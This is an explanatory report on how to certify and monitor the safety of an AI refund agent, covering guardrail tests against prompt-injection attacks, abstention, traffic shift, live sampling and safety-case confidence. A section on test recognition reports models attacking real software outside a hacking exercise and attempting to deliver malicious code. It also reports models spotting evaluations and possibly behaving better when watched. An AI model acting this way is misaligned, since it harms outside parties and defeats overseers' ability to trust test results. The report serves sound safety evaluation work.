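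In the largest test of attacks on a model's inputs, the guardrail looked for hidden commands in documents. It had 903 attacks and 897 harmless documents for certification, and another 597 documents for a final check. These are CRISP's results with GPT-5.4 mini as the guardrail:

| Limit on missed attacks | Attacks missed in the final check | Harmless documents allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None (original instructions) | 38% | 93% |
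| 30% | 18% | 89% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 10% | 1% | 78% |

Jawad and colleagues then repeated the procedure on 50 random splits of the data, with GPT-4o mini as the guardrail. CRISP certified instructions in 49 splits at the 20% limit and in all 50 at the 30% limit, and every certified set stayed within its limit in the final check. The share of missed attacks averaged 9% at the 20% limit and 15% at the 30% limit, well below what the certificates allowed.

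That caution makes certification harder when data is scarce. With 20 candidates and a 10% limit, CPS can certify a candidate only if it misses at most 67 of 903 attacks (7.4%), or five of 149 (3.4%) on a smaller dataset. CPS could not certify any candidate in four of 12 combinations of model, dataset and limit, while CRISP succeeded in all 12. These limits are also loose for a safety filter. To certify instructions at a 1% limit, CPS would need to test them on at least 528 attacks, with none missed.

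### Certified ways to say "I don't know"

A model can go wrong by answering a question that has no answer, or by giving a wrong answer to one that does. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) sets a separate limit for each error. The model answers only if its confidence in the answer passes one threshold and a score for whether the question is answerable, read from the model's internal activations, passes another. The model may answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the answerable ones it would get wrong, with 90% confidence that both limits hold.

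Of five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, two met both limits with this policy. Llama-3.1-8B still answered 12 of the 16 test questions it would get right (75%), compared with five (31%) under a certified threshold on confidence alone. With only 16 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 75% runs from 48% to 93%.

Wagner reran the whole procedure on 100 random splits for each model. Llama-3.1-8B received a certificate in 68 splits, and the smallest model received one in 18. In the final tests, no certified policy exceeded the limit for unanswerable questions, and at most 5.6% of them exceeded the limit for wrong answers.

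The 50% limit is weak, however. Llama-3.1-8B got 42% of the answerable questions right. Out of 100 such questions, it would answer about 32 correctly and could answer up to 29 of the 58 it gets wrong without exceeding the limit, so almost half its answers could be wrong. A much tighter limit would need more data, because each certification set contained only 18 to 22 questions that the model got wrong. Even if a policy answered none of 20 such questions, the upper bound could be no lower than 14%.

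### An average over cases

A filter that stops 95% of harmful replies overall can stop a much smaller share of some kinds. If a tenth of the agent's harmful replies are in Spanish, the filter could miss half of those and none of the others, and its overall miss rate would still be 5%. Spanish-speaking customers would then have much less protection than the certificate suggests.

The operator can set a separate threshold for each language, so that each has its own guarantee. For a 5% limit, this requires at least 19 harmful replies in each language. With exactly 19, the threshold has to be the highest score among them, which may block many good replies. The operator can't extend this to individual customers, because without further assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for every possible input.

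### New kinds of request

Suppose the refund agent has passed its tests for property (b), and the shop then begins to sell children's car seats. Questions about fitting them soon make up 2% of requests, and the agent gives a harmful reply to 5% of these. The overall rate is then at least 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000, even if the agent gives no harmful replies to the other 98%. This is a hundred times the limit, or 1,000 harmful replies a month. The original tests could not have detected this problem because they contained no questions about fitting car seats.

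Reweighting the test results can correct for a change in the mix of requests if the tests covered every kind of request. Suppose disputed orders made up 1% of the tests, and the agent mishandled 1 in 2,000 of them and 1 in 198,000 of the other requests. If disputed orders rise to 5% of requests in January, the operator can give each test on a disputed order five times its previous weight and give the other tests slightly less. The estimated error rate then rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100,000.

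Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result depends more heavily on fewer cases. Here it reduces the effective sample size by only about 14%, but the reduction would be about 70% if disputed orders had made up 0.1% of the tests. Reweighting also assumes that the agent fails on disputed orders as often in January as before. It can't correct for car seats, because none of the test cases involved them.

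The operator can also state how much change the claim allows and calculate the worst case. If no kind of request becomes more than three times as common as in the tests, the failure rate can at most triple. To keep a limit of 1 in 100,000, the operator would then have to show a rate of 1 in 300,000, which takes about 900,000 tests without a failure.

That bound still excludes requests that never occurred in testing. Without any assumption about how the agent handles them, every one counts as a possible failure, so if 2% of traffic is new, the bound is just over 2%. For very rare failures, a worst-case bound is useful only if the operator can justify assuming that traffic will change only within a narrow range.

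### Attackers and updates

If a filter misses 5% of attacks, somebody who tries 20 unrelated ones has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A certificate stating the 5% rate would still be true of a single random attack, but most people would misunderstand it.

Jawad and colleagues tested their guardrails with up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks. The CRISP instructions with a 10% limit let at most two of the 30 attacks succeed, although they had blocked 42% of harmless documents in the earlier test. Instructions from an ordinary optimiser let 80% of the attacks succeed within 40 attempts. The CRISP result is encouraging, but with two successes in 30, the true rate could still be about 20%. Every guardrail also faced the same prepared variants, whereas a real attacker could study one guardrail and adapt to it. The operator can limit each customer's attempts and, wherever a gate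 is possible, should rely on the payment gate, because its proof covers hostile requests.

Updates cause a different problem, because a certificate applies to only one version of the model, its instructions and its tools. A new version may be better on average but worse on a kind of request that matters. If the provider replaces the model every two months and each version needs 300,000 judged replies, the shop would need about 17 full-time reviewers to finish each test before the next update. Testing can start before release if the new version drafts replies to live requests while the old one continues to answer customers. These drafts won't show how customers would react to the new version, so the operator should next release it to perhaps 1% of customers. If it fails once in 1,000 requests, it will give ten harmful replies in a month, instead of the 1,000 it would give if every customer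 had it.

### Models that recognise a test

The tests may also mislead if the model can tell it is being tested. In July 2026, during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

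AISI then examined how common such conduct is (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). It ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 simulated exercises, several times each, and counted how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Attempts to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
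|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |

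Opus 5.5's clean record would normally support an upper bound of 1% to 3% on its attack rate, depending on how similar the three runs of each exercise are. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its written reasoning in 2% of runs, and identified the purpose of the test in 45% when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment.

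Recognizing a test can also make a model's results look worse, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high. But models sometimes believe this during real work. OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic, and Mythos 5 described its real victim as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real.

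Many models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 conversations as tests or real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three companies did best in its family. These figures measure how well models recognise tests when asked, not whether they think about tests unprompted or act differently because of them.

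A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether the model has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When asked, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without prompting fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

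Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that models misbehaved more when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a newer finding by Knecht and colleagues that when a reasoning model states it is being tested, the statement has little effect on what it does. Both findings can be true, since the effect may differ between models and a model may act on a suspicion it never writes down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

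Suppose the refund agent recognises 90% of test requests as tests and never fails on those. Then 300,000 tests without a failure provide only as much evidence as 30,000, and the upper bound on its error rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the results provide no evidence about how it behaves with customers. Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress this recognition, but a shop that rents its model can't.

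### Sampling live traffic

The most direct remedy is to judge replies that the agent has already sent to real customers. If the shop selects them at random afterwards, the agent has no information about which ones the panel will read. The sample also reflects the current mix of requests, including new ones.

Suppose the panel reads 1,000 replies a day, which takes two or three people at a minute per reply. After the car seats raise the harmful rate to 1 in 1,000, the panel will see an average of one harmful reply a day and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one within three days. By then the agent will have sent about 100 harmful replies. If the shop can identify unfamiliar requests and the panel spends half its reading on them, it will see about 25 harmful replies a day. The panel must then reweight the results to estimate the overall rate.

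Confirming that the rate is still below 1 in 100,000 takes much longer. At 1,000 replies a day, it takes 300 days with no harmful replies.

The panel also needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. The betting method behind confidence sequences can keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, however often the panel checks. The gambler again starts with $1, this time betting that the rate of harmful replies is 1 in 1,000 rather than the permitted 1 in 100,000. Each harmful reply multiplies the money by 100, and each acceptable one reduces it by about 0.1%. The panel raises the alarm if the money reaches $20.

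But after a month of clean replies, the gambler has almost nothing left. If the car-seat questions begin then, the gambler needs about nine days to recover the losses and reach $20. The CUSUM method, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced for factory inspection in 1954, avoids this delay by topping the total up to $1 whenever it falls lower. This free money means that a false alarm will eventually happen, so the operator sets a higher target. With a target of $1,000, the alarm sounds when two harmful replies appear within about 2,300 sampled replies.

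| True rate of harmful replies | Average time to an alarm, at 1,000 sampled replies a day |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (the limit) | 12 years |
| 3 in 100,000 | A year and a half |
| 1 in 10,000 | Two months |
| 1 in 1,000 | Two days |

The monitor is therefore good at detecting a sudden, large deterioration, but an error rate three times the limit could go undetected for longer than most versions of the agent stay in use.

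### When a certificate should lapse

A certificate for the refund agent should list the conditions that will end it. It should end immediately if the model, its instructions, its tools or the filter change, if the monitor raises an alarm, or if someone discovers an attack that works repeatedly. If the calculation allowed each kind of request to become three times as common, the certificate should also end when any kind exceeds that limit. It also needs an expiry date, because customers' habits can change too gradually to trigger any of these rules.

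The rule for unfamiliar requests has to be strict. If the agent might fail on 5% of them, those failures alone could reach the limit of 1 in 100,000 requests once unfamiliar requests make up 1 in 5,000, so the shop could not wait until they were 2% of its traffic.

When the certificate expires, the shop could keep the agent running for the kinds of request it was tested on and pass unfamiliar ones to staff. But the program that recognises unfamiliar requests also makes mistakes. If car-seat questions are 2% of traffic and the program misses a tenth of them, the agent will still give harmful replies to 1 request in 10,000, which is ten times the limit.

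## Combining the evidence into one confidence figure

The refund agent's operator may have a proof about the payment gate, 300,000 test requests without a harmful reply, calibration records for the judge, and assumptions about next month's customers. Whoever decides whether to release the agent needs to know how much confidence in its safety these justify together. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power use a safety case for this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context.

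### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is usually a tree with a claim at the top, such as property (a), the $500 payment limit. More specific claims sit below it, with an argument for why the top claim follows from them, and the lowest claims rest on evidence such as a proof or a test log. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a stricter version of this method, also called Assurance 2.0. The lower claims should together imply the higher one, and any condition that this inference depends on becomes an explicit "side-claim". For example, a proof that the gate refuses unapproved payments establishes property (a) only with the side-claim that every payment goes through the gate.

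Evidence enters the argument in two steps. The first is a "measured claim" about what somebody observed, such as "reviewers read 300,000 test replies and found none harmful". The second is a "useful claim" about what that observation means, such as "fewer than 1 in 100,000 replies to customers are harmful". For AI systems, much of the doubt is about whether the second claim follows from the first.

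Developers and reviewers then search for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim, its evidence or the reasoning may be wrong. They must refute each defeater, change the system to remove it, or accept it as a residual risk they judge negligible. Until then, the claim and every claim that depends on it count as unsupported. The search is necessary because people who write a safety case for their own product want it to succeed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) therefore recommends reviewers from outside the company, and cites a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch.

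In Assurance 2.0, assessors also consider how much a piece of evidence adds to what people already believed. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an invented example in which a correct program passes its tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one passes 33% of the time. A pass raises confidence that the program is correct from 98.5% to 99.5%, so most of the final figure comes from prior belief.

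### A small doubt can outweigh a tight bound

According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a safety case should state how safe the system is and how confident people can be in that assessment. These two judgements can be combined into one probability of failure.

Suppose that a failure rate is at most b if some assumption holds, and that the operator's doubt about the assumption, meaning the probability that it is false, is d. With probability 1 − d the assumption holds, and a request fails with a probability of at most b. With probability d the assumption is false, and in the worst case every request fails. The overall probability that a request fails is therefore at most

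(1 − d)b + d.

If b is 1 in 100,000 and d is 1%, the result is 1.001%, about a thousand times b. Improving b to 1 in a billion would lower the result only to 1.000%. With b still at 1 in 100,000, the operator would have to be 99.999% sure of the assumption to bring the result down to 2 in 100,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observe in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim, so d is rarely zero.

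The 1% is an average over what the operator doesn't know. There is a 99% chance that the agent stays within its limit and a 1% chance that it does worse, perhaps much worse, so the figure does not mean that the agent will probably fail 10,000 times a month.

The worst case is too pessimistic if a false assumption would not make every request fail. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report gives a general formula that replaces the final d with d times the risk that would apply if the argument were wrong. When the shop began to sell car seats, the rate of harmful replies rose to 1 in 1,000. If the rate could go no higher, a 1% doubt would raise the overall probability of a harmful reply only from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. The operator can sometimes enforce such a limit, for example by capping daily payments.

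Clean tests can also rule out the worst case, an agent that fails on every request, because it would fail the first test. After 3,000 clean tests, a 1% doubt about an assumption adds at most about 1.3 in a million to the probability of failure. But this works only if a false assumption would have shown up in the tests. Clean tests do not reduce doubt about whether the tests resemble real use or whether the judge recognises harmful replies.

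### Ten premises at 99%

Most arguments need several premises. Suppose a conclusion follows from ten premises, and the operator is 99% confident in each. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the ten 1% doubts, or 10%. The operator can therefore be at least 90% confident in the conclusion, whether or not the premises are independent.

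If an argument needs ten premises to be true and each has 99% confidence, the confidence that all ten are true is at least 90%. It is exactly 90% if no two premises are ever false together, 90.4% (0.99¹⁰) if the premises are independent, and 99% if they are all true or all false together. With 100 such premises, the guaranteed minimum is zero, and independent premises give 37%. A more thorough argument can therefore get a lower figure than a careless one because its writers listed more of their assumptions.

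Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend adding the doubts or multiplying the confidences. In 2025 they stopped recommending either for general use, because the results were very low and hardly reflected the structure of the argument. They now choose a formula according to how the premises are related. The table shows the results for three premises with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| Relation between the premises | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
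|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| All needed, each more likely once the earlier ones hold (89% and 95%) | Multiply the conditional confidences | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
| Each supports the conclusion alone, but they overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
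| Each supports the conclusion alone, for independent reasons | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of formula affects the result here more than any plausible change in the three inputs, and the higher figures can overstate confidence. Suppose testing alone makes an engineer 95% sure that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code alone makes the engineer 90% sure. Multiplying the 5% and 10% doubts leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. But if the engineer was already 80% sure before seeing either result, this counts the prior belief twice. Bayes' rule gives 97.7% if the two pieces of evidence are independent, which leaves more than four times as much doubt as the first method.

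Averaging can mislead in a different way. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, two hazards and their combination make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and the confidence that the system handles them is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively. The weighted average, 90.5%, is the confidence that the system will handle whichever case arises. But the confidence that it would handle all three can't be higher than 80%. A claim that something never happens, such as property (a), requires the system to handle every case.

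### A trial on cyber misuse

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate a confidence figure for part of a published safety case template. The template is for arguing that releasing an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because the model lacks the ability to help attackers. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so they worked out a branch that relies on a quick response. Its claim is that the developer will need at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline: up to one day for monitoring to detect the attack, five for the developer to update the safety case, and one more to shut the model down.

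For illustration, they assumed confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in these three steps, given the evidence, and 70% to 90% in four side-claims. One side-claim was that a rehearsal of the shutdown had been realistic. A possible defeater was that managers under commercial pressure might keep the model online.

Multiplying the seven figures gives an overall confidence of 17%, and adding up their doubts leaves a confidence of zero. To reach 95% by either method, each figure would have to be about 99.3%. These seven figures cover only a small part of the whole case.

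Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example and concluded that multiplication was correct because each step depends on the ones before it, so their newer formulas do not raise the result. However, the 17% is the confidence that every step meets its own deadline. The seven-day claim would still be true if detection took two days and the update took three, so 17% confidence in the argument does not make the claim 83% likely to be false.

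The calculation was more useful for comparisons. Again with assumed values, resolving the doubt about detection would raise the figure from 17% to 25%, while resolving the doubt about the shutdown would raise it only to 20%. The developer should probably work on detection first.

### Asking experts, or copies of a language model

No data exist on how often a developer shuts down its own product within a day, so experts have to estimate such figures. In the Delphi method, experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their estimates over several rounds.

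Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, in 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave estimates for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers varied less between rounds.

As a check, they asked the copies about 100 events that were resolved after the model's training data ended. The copies were better calibrated than the users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, meaning their stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. But calibration is a weak test on its own. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered "40%" every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

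The copies then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the cyber case was true. Seven estimates were between 62% and 73%. The estimate for the eighth defeater, that models would scheme to get around the training used to test them, was 19%. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method is reproducible and potentially more transparent than a human panel. They expect it to become more useful as models improve, but think that for now developers would use human experts, alone or with help from models.

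The panel has the advantage that an outside reviewer can rerun it and inspect its instructions. But 50 copies of one model share training and many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people. Averaging does not remove shared mistakes, as Sunkavalli's essay-marking study showed. A developer could also try several models and wordings and report the most favourable result. A reviewer should therefore repeat the exercise with a different model and compare some of the answers with those of human specialists.

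Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could calculate a trustworthy probability for a safety case as a whole. They consider it more realistic for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks. As of December 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a safety case with an overall probability. Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that its model is unable to scheme. Outside reviewers who applied Assurance 2.0 to that case in 2026 raised new concerns that affect its scope and its use in decisions.

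### False precision or a necessary number

Many people who write and review safety cases distrust such figures. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* By Barrett and colleagues' count, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and five had no clear opinion. Some doubted that anyone can reliably turn qualitative evidence into a number.

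The most detailed criticism comes from Graydon and Holloway, who reviewed 12 methods in 2017 and found that many could give absurd results. In one example, confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. In another, a method averaged two premises with confidences of 95% and 50% to get 72.5%. Splitting the stronger premise into ten parts, each still at 95%, raised the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Graydon and Holloway also found that the methods' inventors usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against past cases.

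Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method multiplies by the confidence in the list of hazards, so a worthless list would make the overall confidence very low. They add that reviewers using Assurance 2.0 would reject an argument with such a weak premise before calculating anything. They call the splitting example contrived because each smaller piece of evidence would deserve less confidence than the whole.

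The reply about the list of hazards is convincing. The reply about splitting depends on assessors lowering their figures by the right amount. Even with both replies, the method remains unvalidated, because nobody has shown that safety cases with a calculated confidence of 95% are right about 95% of the time.

Confidence expressed in words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that American officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to its failure. As a counterexample, they cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates that did not reflect engineers' serious concerns.

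The best argument for stating a confidence figure is that a decision to release a system implies one anyway. Suppose the shop would gain $50,000 from releasing a safe agent and lose $1 million from releasing an unsafe one. Releasing the agent makes financial sense only if the probability that it is unsafe is below about 4.8%. A manager who won't estimate that probability still has to decide whether to release the agent, and so has to act as if the probability were above or below 4.8%.

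Some researchers have proposed alternatives to a single probability. One is to count defeaters, so that "12|15" means the developers have resolved 12 of 15. This count gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one. *Certus* (2025) is a language for safety cases that expresses confidence as fuzzy sets, which represent vague judgements such as "very high" without an exact value. These methods avoid false precision, but the shop can't use them directly to check whether its doubt is below 4.8%.

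In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement. They put the soundness of the argument and the search for defeaters first, and use probabilities mainly to compare arguments and decide where more work is worthwhile. For a release decision, a reasonable compromise is to publish the list of doubts and the minimum confidence that results from adding them. This minimum will often be too low, but it requires no assumption about whether the doubts are independent, and readers who disagree with an entry can replace it and recalculate.

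### The refund agent's three properties

The table applies this to properties (a) and (b). The doubts are invented, but the shop's staff and an outside reviewer might agree on figures like these.

| Property | Premise | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| (a) No payment over $500 without approval | The specification expresses the rule that the shop intends | 0.3% |
| | The gate in use is the version in the proof | 0.1% |
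| | No payment can reach the bank by another route | 1% |
| | The agent cannot create approvals | 0.4% |
| | The computer and database work as the proof assumes | 0.2% |
| (b) Fewer than 1 in 100,000 replies are harmful | The rate in testing was below the limit, given 300,000 clean results | 5% |
| | The review panel recognises harmful replies | 3% |
| | The test requests resemble those that customers will send | 5% |
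| | The agent behaves the same with customers as in tests | 5% |
| | The model, instructions and tools have not changed | 0.5% |

For property (a), the doubts add up to 2%, so the confidence is at least 98%. Half of that doubt concerns a second route to the bank. If the shop has the bank accept only payments with the gate's digital signature, and this cuts that half to 0.1%, the minimum confidence rises to 98.9%.

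Operating experience can also add confidence, because a program can detect violations by comparing the bank's own records with the list of approvals. With the original 2% doubt, the chance of a violation in the first month is at most 2%. After a month without one, the chance for the next month is at most about 0.5%, if nothing changes and no attacker discovers a new route.

For property (b), the doubts add up to 18.5%, which lowers the confidence figure from 95% to a minimum of 81.5%. The 95% accounts only for the 5% doubt about the rate in testing, a figure that assumes a uniform prior. More tests of the same kind could never raise the minimum above 86.5%, because they don't reduce the other four doubts. Reading 300,000 randomly chosen replies to real customers would remove most of the doubt about unrealistic requests and about different behaviour in tests, and could raise the minimum to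 about 91%, but it would take the panel 300 days.

The doubts also account for most of the expected harm. If a false premise meant that 1 in 1,000 replies was harmful, the last four doubts would together contribute an average of 135 harmful replies a month, compared with a limit of ten.

The operator could make a weaker claim with more confidence. With 300,000 clean results, there would be almost no statistical doubt that the rate of harmful replies is below 1 in 10,000. The results would still support that limit at 95% confidence if the panel missed 90% of harmful replies, or if the agent recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well only in those. The weaker claim is probably the better one to publish, with the lower rate as a target for later.

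For property (c), that the agent never deceives a customer, the shop should not give a figure. It could be perhaps 97% confident that the agent never states a return deadline that differs from the order database. But to conclude that the agent never deceives, the shop would also have to assume that an agent which is right about deadlines is honest about everything else, and there is no evidence for this. If somebody gave that assumption a probability of 50%, multiplying the two would give about 48%, a figure that mainly reflects a guess. Under Assurance 2.0, the claim about deception remains unsupported.

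### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who sees a figure such as "95% confident that the system is safe" should ask:

1. What exactly is the claim, and for which version, users and conditions does it hold?
2. What failure rate does "safe" allow, and did the developer choose it before testing?
3. Is the 95% a confidence level from a statistical procedure, a degree of belief, or the result of combining several judgements?
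4. How confident were the developers before they had the evidence, and how probable would the same evidence be if the claim were false?
5. Who or what decided whether an output was a failure, and how many failures would that judge miss?
6. Which premises does the figure depend on, how large is the doubt about each, and what is the result if the doubts are simply added?
7. Where did the probabilities for those premises come from, and would a different panel give similar ones?
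8. If the most doubtful premise is false, how much harm could the system do before somebody notices and stops it?
9. Who tried to prove the claim wrong, did they depend on the developer, and which of their objections remain open?
10. What change or new evidence would make the developer withdraw the figure?
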